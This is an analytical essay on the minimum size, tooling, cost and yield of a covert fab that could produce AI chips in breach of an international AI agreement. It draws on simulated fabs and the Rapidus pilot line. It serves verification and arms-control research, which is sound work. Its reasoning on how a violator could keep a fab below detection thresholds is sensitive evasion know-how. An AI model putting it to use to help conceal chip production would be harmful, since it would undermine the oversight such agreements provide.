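# The smallest secret factory that could make AI chips

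## What an AI chip fab does, and what "minimum viable" means

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that builds electronic circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Fabs make the processors that train and run modern AI systems, and only a few plants can make the best ones. Most proposals for an international agreement to limit AI therefore focus on chips. Each state would declare the AI chips it holds and the fabs that make them, and the other states would check these declarations. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification broadly, as any process that lets member states assess each other's compliance.

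Part of that checking is straightforward, because a declared fab has an address that inspectors can visit. It is harder for a verifier to determine whether another party could make AI chips in a plant too small for anyone to notice. Such a plant would be a covert fab, meaning one that a party to the agreement runs without declaring it. How small it could be depends first on what has to happen inside.

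### From wafer to AI chip

A chip begins as a design. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, and the designers tailor the circuit to one process node, or generation of chipmaking. Nodes have labels such as 7 nm, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. Design needs engineers and computers but no factory, so it adds little to the physical size of a covert project. Special machines then write the pattern of each layer onto a photomask, a plate that works rather like a stencil.

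The wafer is a polished disc of very pure silicon, typically 300 mm across in advanced fabs. One machine deposits a thin film of material on it. Other machines then coat the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light onto it through the photomask, and apply a developer that opens gaps in the resist. An etching tool removes the film under the gaps, and a wash removes the remaining resist, leaving a patterned film. At some layers, an ion implanter shoots dopants into chosen regions of the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Polishing with a chemical slurry flattens the surface again, cleaning removes residue, and measuring tools check for defects.

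The fab repeats this process layer after layer. The early layers form the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and the later ones form the metal wiring that connects them. According to IAPS, the whole process takes hundreds of individual steps.

Repetition affects the size of a fab more than the number of steps does. A wafer returns to the same kinds of machine many times, so a production line doesn't need hundreds of different tools. But it does need every kind of machine the process uses. A fab with excellent printing equipment but no way to etch can't make chips.

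Lithography, the printing step, largely determines how fine the circuit can be. The most advanced fabs use extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), with light of 13.5 nm wavelength, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines. An older method, immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet), uses 193 nm light and puts water between the lens and the wafer, which lets the lens focus a finer pattern than it could through air. For still finer patterns, a fab can use multi-patterning, which splits one fine layer into several rounds of printing and etching. This takes more time, and each extra round could misalign the pattern or ruin the wafer, but it can still produce AI chips. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which export controls cut off from EUV machines, makes Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip on a 7 nm-class node, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. An agreement that tracked only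 EUV machines would miss fabs that use this method.

A finished wafer carries a grid of rectangular chips called dies. Yield is the share of dies that work, and it depends on the defect density, the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre of wafer. A larger die is more likely to contain a fatal flaw, and AI processors are among the largest dies in production, so the same defect density lowers yield more for AI chips than for phone chips.

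The wafers usually leave the fab at this point for another plant, where machines cut them into dies, test the dies and package the good ones. Most AI accelerators have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips, beside the processor, and advanced packaging joins the two closely enough to work as one device. To make Nvidia's H100, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC packages one processor with six HBM stacks. The memory comes from other companies' fabs, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists only three producers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Memory can limit output more than processors do, and SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of HBM to hold back Huawei's production of AI chips. A covert fab that made working processor dies would still need a stockpile of HBM or a second covert line to make it, unless its owner settled for a chip design without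 HBM.

### Commercial fabs and pilot lines

The usual measure of a fab's size is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production each month. Unless otherwise stated, these are 300 mm wafers. A large commercial fab starts tens of thousands a month. To process that many, its owner buys many copies of each machine and balances their numbers so that the expensive ones are rarely idle.

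A pilot line is a complete or nearly complete production line that its owner runs to develop and test a process, not to sell chips in volume. It needs far fewer machines of each kind than a high-volume fab, and it does not matter much if they sit idle for part of the day.

Commercial fabs are large in large part for economic reasons. IAPS notes that advanced processes use larger 300 mm wafers partly because each wafer has a higher fixed cost at those nodes, and a bigger wafer spreads that cost over more chips. Pilot lines are the obvious evidence for how small a fab can be and still make advanced circuits, though a line that occasionally makes a good test chip falls short of one that makes large AI processors every month.

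### Why new chips matter once the old ones are on a register

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition of states locate existing AI chips and separately track new ones as they come out of production. Koopmanschap and Barten also separate these tasks, and they point out that if the tracking of new chips works, inspectors need to hunt for hidden chips only when the agreement starts, because no more can reach unmonitored sites afterwards.

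That reasoning doesn't hold for chips from a covert fab, which have no serial number on file, no invoice and no customer. Because they never enter the register, an audit of it would not show that any were missing.

At first, though, chips that a violator had held back might matter more. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite would be about 300,000 chips. Smuggling has already moved computing power on that scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) reached China in breach of US export controls through 2025.

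A party that hid only existing chips would be left with an ageing stock, however, while a hidden fab would let it replace them and add more. The draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts the sale of chipmaking equipment more tightly than the sale of chips. According to its notes, this is because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, whereas manufacturing capacity can go on supplying them for many.

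Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists the undeclared fab as one of three ways to produce AI chips in secret. A state could also under-report the output of a declared fab, or install undeclared machines inside one, but inspectors would at least know which building to search. The nuclear record that Baker reviews gives some reason to worry about the buildings nobody declares. An earlier inspection system for nuclear non-proliferation concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons in spite of it. (In every known case the weapons programme came to light, or its government abandoned it, before it produced a weapon.)

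Much of the thinking on AI verification assumes that this will not happen with chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that many of the approaches they survey require secret chip production to be infeasible. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) accordingly proposes measures that include surveillance for new fab construction and control over critical equipment and materials such as silicon wafers.

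### Three quantities and a condition

Whether a covert fab could succeed comes down to three quantities:

- The **smallest working line** is the least equipment that can carry a wafer through every step to a working AI chip.
- The **smallest useful output** is the fewest chips that would give the violator something the agreement exists to prevent.
- The **largest hidden size** is the size above which other parties would probably find a covert fab before it had delivered useful output.

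A covert fab is viable only if the largest hidden size exceeds both the smallest working line and the size of fab that the smallest useful output calls for. Chips and factories come in different units, so the comparison needs a conversion. Suppose the violator needs *N* chips within *T* months of production, each wafer carries *d* dies, and a fraction *y* of those dies end up in working accelerators. The fab must then start at least

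*w* = *N* / (*d* × *y* × *T*)

wafers a month. If a fab can stay hidden up to a size of *H* wafer starts a month, and the smallest working line handles *L*, a covert fab is viable only when *H* is greater than *L* and also greater than *w*.

If *H* is below *L*, nobody can build a complete line small enough to hide. If *H* is above *L* but below *w*, a state could run a working secret line but gain nothing of consequence from it in the time it has. A longer campaign lets a smaller fab reach the same total, but it also gives foreign intelligence services longer to find it, so both *w* and *H* depend on the campaign's length.

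The smallest useful output is probably the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because it depends on what the agreement forbids and on how good AI methods have become. It could be low under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would prohibit any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities and any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a computation). An H100 performs roughly 10^15 of these operations a second at a precision common in training, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, reaching the training limit would take about 29,000 H100-days, which is 1,000 chips for a month or 80 chips for a year.

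By that measure, a very small fab would be enough. But Scher and colleagues set a cautious limit, and some existing models exceed it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate is at about four times the limit. A violator could therefore break the agreement without gaining anything dangerous. The number of chips that would matter strategically may be far higher, and nobody knows it with confidence. Scher and Thiergart ask whether verifiers should monitor data centres above 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, and conclude that current information cannot settle the question.

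Whatever the right figure is, it tends to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given AI capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later, and three more years would shrink the requirement by another factor of 27. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms partly for this reason. Koopmanschap and Barten consider covert fabs infeasible today, but because of the same trend they expect them to become feasible as compute thresholds come down.

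### Why profit is the wrong test

In the chip industry, a "minimum viable" fab would naturally mean the smallest one that pays for itself. A state that wants to break an agreement doesn't need its fab to pay for itself. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments might spend billions of dollars on AI projects and possibly billions more on evading verification. They warn against concluding that a state must use a particular method because companies do, since companies may use it only to save money.

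A fab that can operate at a loss doesn't need much of what makes commercial fabs large. Companies want high yield because, as IAPS explains, it translates directly into profit. A state that wanted a few thousand chips could throw most of its dies away, leave a lithography machine idle for half the week, or use slow multi-patterning where a company would have bought EUV. It could also pay staff and maintenance bills that sales to customers would never cover.

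Money cannot buy a new EUV machine if ASML will not sell one, and money alone cannot supply engineers who know how to make an unfamiliar process work. Low yield also makes a fab harder to hide, even if its owner can afford the wasted wafers. A line that yields 10% has to start eight times as many wafers as one that yields 80% to deliver the same number of working chips. Its owner must either bring in eight times the wafers and run a bigger plant, or keep a small plant secret for eight times as long.

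## The smallest complete set of tools

The owner of a fab can shrink it by buying fewer copies of each machine, but still needs at least one of each. A line that starts one wafer a day needs the same kinds of etchers, furnaces and measuring tools as a line that starts twenty. Any chip line therefore has a minimum set of equipment, floor area and cost, which depends on the process and hardly at all on how many wafers the owner wants.

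### One of everything

Chipmakers do not publish the tool lists of their advanced fabs. The best public substitutes are simulated fabs that industrial engineers build to test scheduling methods. Hassoun, Kopp and colleagues (2019), in *A New High-Volume/Low-Mix Simulation Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, describe one that makes two products at 5,100 wafer starts a week. An Intel engineer is among the authors, and they wanted the model to match a modern fab in scale and complexity. A wafer of the more complex product goes through 632 steps, and the fab has 105 types of tool:

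| Family | What the tools do | Types | Tools in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Print the pattern | 11 | 207 |
| Dry etch | Remove film with an electrically charged gas | 21 | 366 |
| Wet etch | Remove film and residue with liquids | 14 | 113 |
| Diffusion | Heat batches of wafers in furnaces | 10 | 73 |
| Dielectric | Deposit insulating films | 10 | 61 |
| Thin films | Deposit metal and other films | 11 | 89 |
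| Implant | Shoot dopants into the silicon | 9 | 36 |
| Planarization | Polish the surface flat | 6 | 33 |
| Lithography metrology | Check the printed pattern | 4 | 55 |
| Film metrology | Measure the films | 2 | 4 |
| Defect inspection | Look for flaws | 7 | 17 |
| Total | | 105 | 1,054 |

The number of machine types seems to change little with the size of the fab. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues, 2025) compares this model with an older one from the industry consortium SEMATECH, which has 275 machines of 103 types. The newer model has almost four times as many machines but only 105 types. However, Hassoun and colleagues decided in advance that a realistic model should have more than 100 types, so 105 is partly an expert judgement and not a count from a real factory.

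More complicated processes need more types of tool, though the number grows slowly. Hassoun and Kalir (2017), in *Towards a New Simulation Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, describe a widely used model from 1995 with 68 types of tool and a little over 200 steps per product. The 2019 model has roughly three times as many steps but only about 50% more types. Hassoun and Kalir add that recent processes can have around a thousand steps. Extending the trend that far gives about 125 types. If the number of types has levelled off, as the comparison with the SEMATECH model suggests, it would still be about 105.

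A 7 nm-class line that uses only immersion DUV would therefore need between 105 and 125 distinct tools. A 5 nm-class line with EUV would probably need about the same number. It would add an EUV scanner (the machine that projects the pattern onto the wafer) and equipment to handle EUV resist and masks, but drop some of the deposition and etching tools that multi-patterning requires. It would still need the older DUV scanners for most layers. *IEDM 2019 – TSMC 5nm Process*, from the chip-industry site SemiWiki, estimates that TSMC's 5 nm process uses about 70 masks, of which only about 15 are for EUV.

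The number of machines could be somewhat lower, because Hassoun and colleagues count each dry-etch chamber as a tool and several chambers can share one machine. *Semiconductor Fabs I* (2025), an engineer's guide to fab equipment, describes a machine with four chambers around a central robot. The chambers grow an oxide film, add nitrogen to it, heat it and deposit silicon on top while the wafer stays in vacuum. At four chambers per machine, the 21 types of etch chamber would fit into six machines. About 100 machines is a reasonable round figure for the smallest working line.

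That figure leaves out the equipment for making photomasks and the plant that supplies a fab with services, both of which the industry body SEMI lists separately. It also leaves out packaging.

Estimates of the cost of such a line are rough. *Semiconductor Fabs I* puts the price of a fab tool at $1 million or more, so a hundred would cost at least $100 million. The real figure must be well above that, because some tools are far more expensive. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, values about 90 immersion scanners at $5–7 billion, or roughly $55–80 million each, and puts EUV machines at $150–400 million each. If the hundred tools cost an average of $5 million, which is only an assumption, the set would cost $500 million before any EUV machine. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan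 and Flynn, 2020) reports that equipment accounts for up to 80% of the cost of building a fab, so everything else would add at least $125 million. The total comes to roughly $600 million without EUV and up to $1 billion with it.

Floor area is easier to estimate. If each tool needed 20 square metres of cleanroom, including space for technicians to reach it, a hundred tools would need 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Pumps, power supplies, water treatment and gas storage need additional space around or below the cleanroom.

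### How many copies of each tool

Above the floor, the number of tools depends on output. For each type of tool *i*, the fab needs

*nᵢ* = *W* × *pᵢ* / (*rᵢ* × *uᵢ* × 730), rounded up to a whole number.

Here *W* is wafer starts per month, *pᵢ* is the number of times each wafer passes through that type of tool, *rᵢ* is how many wafers the tool handles per hour, and *uᵢ* is its uptime, the share of time it is fit to run. A month has about 730 hours. Rounding up sets the minimum number of tools, because a line that uses only 2% of an implanter's capacity still needs a whole implanter.

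An EUV scanner that exposes 200 wafers an hour with 80% uptime can make 200 × 0.8 × 730 = 116,800 exposures a month. In a process with 20 EUV layers, that is enough for about 5,800 wafers.

These inputs are reasonable, if a little cautious. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* gives 175 wafers an hour for the EUV machines of that time, and Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* gives 230 for ASML's NXE:3800E, a much newer model. TSMC's 5 nm process also has fewer than 20 EUV layers. With SemiWiki's figure of 15, the same scanner could serve about 7,800 wafers a month. But scanners run slower when layers need more light. SemiWiki reports hearing that TSMC's machines got through more than twice as many wafers as Samsung's because Samsung used a much higher dose on its critical layers.

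A single modern EUV scanner therefore has far more capacity than a small line needs. At 100 wafers a month, it would expose wafers for about ten hours a month.

This leaves a lot of room for a bad scanner. EUV light is very hard to generate, and a state that tried to build its own machine would probably end up with a weak source. Exposure time is roughly inversely proportional to the power of the light. With a source 2% as strong, the scanner in the example would expose about 4 wafers an hour and could serve about 117 wafers a month. With 3% it could serve about 175. The uptime of a homemade machine might also be much worse, and at 40% these figures would halve. No company would run such a machine in production, but a hundred wafers a month is well above the one-wafer-a-day line at the start of this section. A verifier who dismissed a prototype scanner because it was too slow for commercial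 use could make a serious mistake. (Its optics would still have to print the pattern accurately, and more time doesn't fix poor optics.)

Slower tools are more likely to limit the output of a line with one of each tool. If an etch chamber takes five minutes per wafer and each wafer visits it ten times, the chamber can process about 775 wafers a month at the 88.5% average availability that Hassoun and colleagues give for dry etch. A fab that wanted 1,000 would have to buy a second chamber, even though its scanner had plenty of spare time. Real etch steps vary widely in length, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a line with one of each tool could process several hundred wafers a month, and perhaps a thousand if its owner chose the tools well.

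The model fab is useful as a list of the types of tools a line needs, but its total number of machines is less reliable. By the formula, it would need at most ten scanners to print all its layers at 300 exposures an hour, roughly the speed of a modern immersion scanner, yet it has 207 lithography tools. It would therefore be a poor guide to how many scanners a hidden fab of a given output would have to acquire.

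### What multi-patterning adds

Multi-patterning comes in two forms. One repeats the cycle of printing and etching, adding some of the lines each time. In the other, self-aligned patterning, the fab prints a set of relatively coarse lines, deposits a thin film on their sides and then removes the original lines, leaving two narrow lines for each one printed. Doing this twice gives four lines for each printed one. imec's *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* explains that this quadruple patterning uses only one lithography step and that deposition and etching tools do the rest.

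The result is a dense set of parallel lines, and the fab uses further masks to make the gaps a circuit needs. For one fine metal layer of a 5 nm-class process, the Belgian research centre imec describes an all-immersion method that combines quadruple patterning with three blocking steps. This takes four exposures for a layer that EUV could print in one. According to a SemiWiki article on imec's process options, the fins of a 7 nm transistor, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, need quadruple patterning followed by a cut that requires two masks.

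TSMC's own figures are consistent with this. SemiWiki reports that TSMC claimed in a 2019 conference paper that each EUV layer replaced more than four immersion layers, though the presenter said more than three. At the lower figure, a 5 nm process without EUV would need at least 45 immersion exposures to replace its 15 EUV layers, for a total of about 100. AnandTech estimates more than 110 without EUV and 75–80 with it. For TSMC's 7 nm process, SemiWiki gives 78 masks and AnandTech gives 90–95. TSMC does not publish the numbers, but these differences are too small to change the number of scanners much.

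According to Fedasiuk and Torres, a 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab without EUV has to double or quadruple about a dozen of the most critical ones. They say a common ASML immersion scanner processes 275–330 wafers an hour. To calculate the load on scanners, the table below assumes 300 wafers an hour for immersion, 200 for EUV and 80% uptime for both.

| What one scanner prints | Exposures per wafer | Wafers per month |
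|---|---|---|
| EUV: 20 layers | 20 | 5,840 |
| Immersion: 12 critical layers, each printed twice | 24 | 7,300 |
| Immersion: 12 critical layers, each printed four times | 48 | 3,650 |
| Immersion: every layer of a 5 nm-class process without EUV | 110 | 1,590 |

The last row is an extreme case in which the immersion scanner prints every layer. Commercial fabs print coarse layers on cheaper scanners to keep the expensive ones free, but a small line with an idle immersion scanner could in principle print them on that too, if its engineers adapted the process. The scanner could still process about 1,600 wafers a month.

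Multi-patterning burdens a small line much less than it does a commercial fab, at least in lithography. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs need 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. A company that runs fifty scanners would have to buy dozens more, while a line that uses one scanner for a few hours a week would only have to run it longer.

Equipment costs also don't scale smoothly with output. SemiAnalysis' *EUV Requirements Halved* quotes an estimate by the equipment maker Applied Materials that each extra round of printing and etching takes about $350 million of equipment per 100,000 wafer starts a month, plus $70 a wafer in running costs. At that rate, a line with 500 wafer starts a month would need $1.75 million of extra equipment per round. In practice, it would need none until one of its tools reached capacity, and then it would have to buy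 a whole tool.

An etcher would probably reach capacity first. If multi-patterning raised the number of visits in the earlier example from ten to fifteen, the etch chamber could serve only about 520 wafers a month, down from 775. Each additional exposure also has to align with the ones before it. A line with a single scanner has a small advantage here because every exposure uses the same machine. No two scanners place a pattern in quite the same way, so large fabs often send a wafer back to the same one for its critical layers.

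Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that China has several hundred DUV machines. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of them, the few they missed could still print more wafers than the rest of a small production line could process. Scanner records alone therefore can't rule out a covert fab unless they are nearly complete. They are more useful when combined with records of the other hundred or so tools, all of which the violator also has to get.

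### Idle tools and broken tools

The Memory Guy's blog post on flash memory factories, *Why are NAND Flash Fabs so Huge?*, uses an imaginary factory that paints wafers to explain how commercial fabs balance their tools. A sander handles three wafers an hour, a painter two and a dryer seven. No tool sits idle if the factory has 14 sanders, 21 painters and 6 dryers, which together finish 42 wafers an hour. At any smaller output, some tools sit idle some of the time.

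The smallest version of this factory has one tool of each kind. It finishes two wafers an hour, the most the painter can handle, while the sander is idle a third of the time and the dryer more than two-thirds. That is 0.67 wafers an hour per tool, compared with about 1.02 in the balanced factory. The loss is modest here but much larger in a chip fab, where the tools differ more in speed and wafers return to them many times. Furnaces are an extreme case. Those in the model by Hassoun and colleagues take up to 100–150 wafers in a batch, so they would run almost empty on a line that starts one wafer a day.

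Idle tools waste money, but having no spares is a more serious problem. Hassoun and colleagues give their model at least two tools of every type, because real fabs usually insist on a backup. A single tool would have been enough for each of the ten least-used types in the model. Having two tools of every type would double the smallest line from 105 tools to 210.

In their model, each tool breaks down about once a week on average, so a line of 105 tools would have about 15 breakdowns a day. Planned maintenance also takes tools out of service, and the implanters, polishers and insulator-deposition tools are available only about 80% of the time. If the average tool were available 85% of the time and outages were independent, the chance that all 105 were available at any moment would be less than one in ten million.

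Such a line can still make chips. A wafer needs only one tool at a time, and if that tool is down, the wafer can usually wait. But some steps have to follow one another within a set time, and a wafer that misses the deadline may need reprocessing. In a long breakdown at one of these steps, the owner could therefore lose some wafers as well as time.

INFICON's *Managing One-of-a-Kind Tools*, a guide from a supplier of fab software, estimates that with moderate variability, a wafer spends about 1 / (1 − utilisation) times the processing time at a single tool, including the queue. Utilisation is the share of available time in which the tool is working. To keep the total to three times the processing time, a fab can run a lone tool at 67% utilisation, a pair at 81% and a group of three at 87%. If it ran the lone tool at 87%, wafers would spend almost eight times the processing time there.

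INFICON cites pilot lines as typical of this problem. In its experience, small fabs with many one-of-a-kind tools often take four to five times the theoretical minimum time to finish a wafer, compared with 2.5 to 3 times for larger fabs. The more complex product in the model by Hassoun and colleagues has a minimum of 28.7 days, so it would take roughly four to five months on such a line and about two and a half months in the full-sized fab.

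A violator could avoid most of the queues by starting few wafers. At 20% utilisation, the formula gives a wait of a quarter of the processing time. INFICON warns that the formula does not scale up simply from one tool to a whole fab, but a nearly idle line should still move wafers faster than a busy one. Light use doesn't help when a tool stays broken for months because nobody can get the part. Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, and ASML often does this work itself at its customers' sites. A hidden fab could hardly request such a visit, so its owner would need trained technicians, a stock of parts and probably a second copy of the tools that are hardest to repair. A line meant to run for years would therefore need somewhere between 105 and 210 tools.

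### Cost per wafer and the commercial minimum

Because the floor is a fixed cost, each wafer becomes more expensive as the fab gets smaller. The Memory Guy reproduces a cost curve for NAND flash memory by Scotten Jones, then president of the consultancy IC Knowledge. A wafer costs 1% more to make in a fab that produces 250,000 a month than in an imaginary fab that produces a million. It costs 5% more at 70,000 a month and 50% more at 8,000.

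AI processors are logic chips, which need a different mix of tools, so the NAND curve is only a rough guide to their costs. In *TSMC Arizona Fab Cost Revisited*, Jones (2021) compares a planned 5 nm fab in Arizona, making 20,000 wafers a month, with TSMC's cluster in Taiwan, where he expected each section to reach 80,000. He finds that the smaller size and the loss of savings from clustering together add 10% to the cost of a wafer, and that operating in the United States adds another 7%. His 2020 analysis had put the effect of size at only 3.8%. More recently, TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* used a later version of his cost model and found that a wafer costs TSMC less than 10% more in Arizona than in Taiwan, for all reasons combined. The added cost of making only 20,000 wafers a month therefore seems small.

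Neither curve covers fabs nearly as small as a covert one, so it is safer to start from the fixed cost than to extend the curves downwards. Jones spreads the cost of equipment over five years. On that basis, $500 million of tools adds about $12,000 to the cost of each wafer on a line that starts 700 wafers a month, $83,000 at 100 a month and $274,000 at one a day. These figures exclude staff, materials, maintenance and the building.

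A company could not sell wafers at such prices, and it has reasons besides cost to build bigger. An edition of The Chip Insider's *Megafabs* (2008) argues that simple economies of scale do not explain the popularity of fabs with 80,000 or more wafer starts a month. It puts more weight on management, since a big fab has spare capacity, a broken tool disrupts it less, and its engineers find and fix yield problems sooner. A violator would want these advantages too, but could partly make up for their absence with money.

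The commercial minimum for advanced logic is probably in the thousands or low tens of thousands of wafers a month, depending on how large a cost penalty the owner will accept. The technical minimum is about 100 machines, which can process a few hundred wafers a month. A verifier who looked only for fabs above the commercial minimum would miss fabs ten or more times smaller. The cost would not necessarily deter a government. With only ten working processors per wafer, the equipment for the line that starts 100 wafers a month would cost about $8,300 per processor.

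## Research pilot lines and prototype lines

The estimate of about 100 machines for a complete line comes from simulated fabs. Three real pilot lines offer a rough check. One is in Chitose, on the Japanese island of Hokkaido, where the state-backed company Rapidus is trying to make 2 nm chips. The research centre imec runs another in Leuven, Belgium. The third is the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York, where IBM develops its chip processes.

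### From bare ground to a working transistor

Rapidus is the most useful of the three for judging a covert fab, because it started with no fab and no process. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in 2022, and it broke ground on its fab, IIM-1, in September 2023. According to Rapidus, it completed the cleanroom in 2024 and had connected more than 200 tools by June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* reports that ASML delivered an EUV scanner in December 2024 and that the scanner made its first exposure on 1 April 2025. Rapidus had working transistors by July 2025, 22 months after groundbreaking and little more than three months after the first exposure.

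These were gate-all-around transistors, which are harder to make than the finned transistors in a 7 nm chip. Their gate, the electrode that switches the current on and off, surrounds thin sheets of silicon on every side.

Rapidus's total of more than 200 tools is close to the 210 in a line with two of every type, but the comparison is loose because Rapidus built IIM-1 to grow. It plans to begin volume production at about 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year, so some of the tools are probably extra copies. Rapidus also processes wafers one at a time at steps where other fabs use batches, which lowers the output of some tools and raises costs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. Single-wafer processing would suit a very small line, which could never fill a batch furnace. The Rapidus figure suggests that a couple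 of hundred tools are enough to make an advanced transistor, but it doesn't show whether 100 would be enough.

It is unclear how many wafers the line processes. In July 2025, DIGITIMES reported an estimate of about 7,000 a month from the research firm Omdia. Rapidus is very unlikely to have been starting that many, since it plans to start fewer when volume production begins in 2027. The estimate may instead describe capacity. At 230 wafers an hour and 80% uptime, the company's EUV scanner could print 20 layers on about 6,700 wafers a month.

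Rapidus's pilot line cost far more than the earlier estimate of up to $1 billion for a minimal line with EUV. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) set yearly ceilings on its support for Rapidus, which total ¥920 billion, or about $6 billion, for fiscal years 2022 to 2024. That period ended in March 2025, shortly before the line produced its first transistors. Some of the difference must come from the size of the building, and a violator could save that money, but it would be harder to save on research. METI expects research and development for the 2 nm process to cost about ¥2.6 trillion, compared with ¥1.6 trillion of investment in mass production. The research budget presumably includes the pilot line, because a government agency owns the buildings and equipment and leases them to Rapidus.

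### Transistors, memory and processors

A report of a "first chip" from a new line can mean that engineers have made a working transistor, a working test chip or memory array, or a large processor at a yield that makes production worthwhile. A covert fab would need to achieve the last of these.

To test a transistor, engineers touch fine probes to its contacts and measure how the current changes with voltage. A wafer can hold so many test transistors that a line can pass this test even if most of them fail. According to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025), Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not disclose how many working chips the first run had produced.

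Memory is a much stricter test. A processor keeps the data it is working on in SRAM (static random-access memory), which is made of the same kind of transistors as the rest of the chip. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors to hold one bit. If the six transistors differ too much, the cell can lose its bit when the processor reads it. An advanced processor has hundreds of millions of cells, and nearly all must work.

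Suppose a processor has 300 million cells, and the mismatch between transistors varies from cell to cell along a bell curve. If a cell can tolerate a mismatch of up to four standard deviations in the harmful direction, about 9,500 cells on each chip will fail. At five standard deviations, about 86 will fail, and at six, most chips will have no failures at all. The fab could get from five to six by reducing the variation by only a sixth. Designers add spare cells to replace a few bad ones, but a line on which 99.99% of cells worked would still make chips with 30,000 dead cells each, too many for the spares to replace.

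Rapidus seems to have had trouble with this step. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) describes working memory cells as considerably harder for the company than transistors. In *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (东方财富网, 2026), a Chinese news report, unnamed insiders said in November 2026 that Rapidus had not yet made usable SRAM, although it needed stable production by the summer to keep to its schedule. They also said it was struggling to control dust and particles in its cleanroom.

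Rapidus has not confirmed this. It told reporters that its research was confidential and that it still aimed to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). It also pointed to an expert panel that had found progress in September. But the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported in December that the performance of the memory cells was well behind schedule, according to 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本"芯片国家队"推迟出货* (2026). SRAM is therefore probably holding Rapidus back, even if some cells work. heise's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer* notes that a fab's first test runs usually consist of small chips with simple SRAM cells. Rapidus took 22 months to go from an empty site to a transistor, and 16 months later it apparently still lacked memory good enough for a product.

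Part of the reason may be that engineers have to wait for wafers. If a wafer takes two and a half months to pass through the line, they can complete about six rounds of testing and improvement in 16 months. If it takes five months, they can complete only three. They can test several variants at once and check some stages separately, but certain faults appear only on a finished wafer. On a line without spare tools, one long breakdown can use up the time for a whole round.

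A large processor is harder still to make because of its area. Suppose a line leaves an average of one fatal flaw per square centimetre, scattered at random. About 90% of test chips measuring a tenth of a square centimetre would have no flaw. Only about one in 3,000 processors measuring 8 square centimetres, roughly the size of the H100's die, would have none. The same line could therefore make mostly flawless test chips and still be useless for making AI processors. METI's plan for 2026 requires Rapidus to meet a defect-density target on the pilot line, but Rapidus has published no yield figure.

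Rapidus will make standard chips first and will not mass-produce high-performance AI chips until fiscal 2028 or later, according to a Nikkei report relayed in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026). Fiscal 2028 begins in April 2028, more than four and a half years after Rapidus broke ground. The delay concerns the process design kit, the set of rules and transistor data that engineers need to design a chip for a particular fab. Rapidus expects to finish the kit for AI chips only around 2028.

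A covert fab could take less time than Rapidus's four and a half years. Rapidus blames the delay on customers who keep asking for more, whereas a violator could settle on a design early and accept a slower chip. Rapidus also chose one of the hardest processes in the world for its first attempt. A violator could choose a 7 nm-class process, which has simpler transistors and which several companies have already mastered. However, Rapidus has had an enormous amount of help and has never had to hide anything.

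### imec and Albany

The line in Leuven is much older than Rapidus and has a different purpose. Chipmakers and their suppliers use it to test processes years before production. Imec (2026) reports more than 12,000 square metres of cleanroom in total, including a 2,000-square-metre extension opened in February 2026 for its NanoIC project. Wiley Industry News' *Imec opens NanoIC pilot line to promote sub-2 nm chip technology* (2026) reports plans for another 4,000 square metres.

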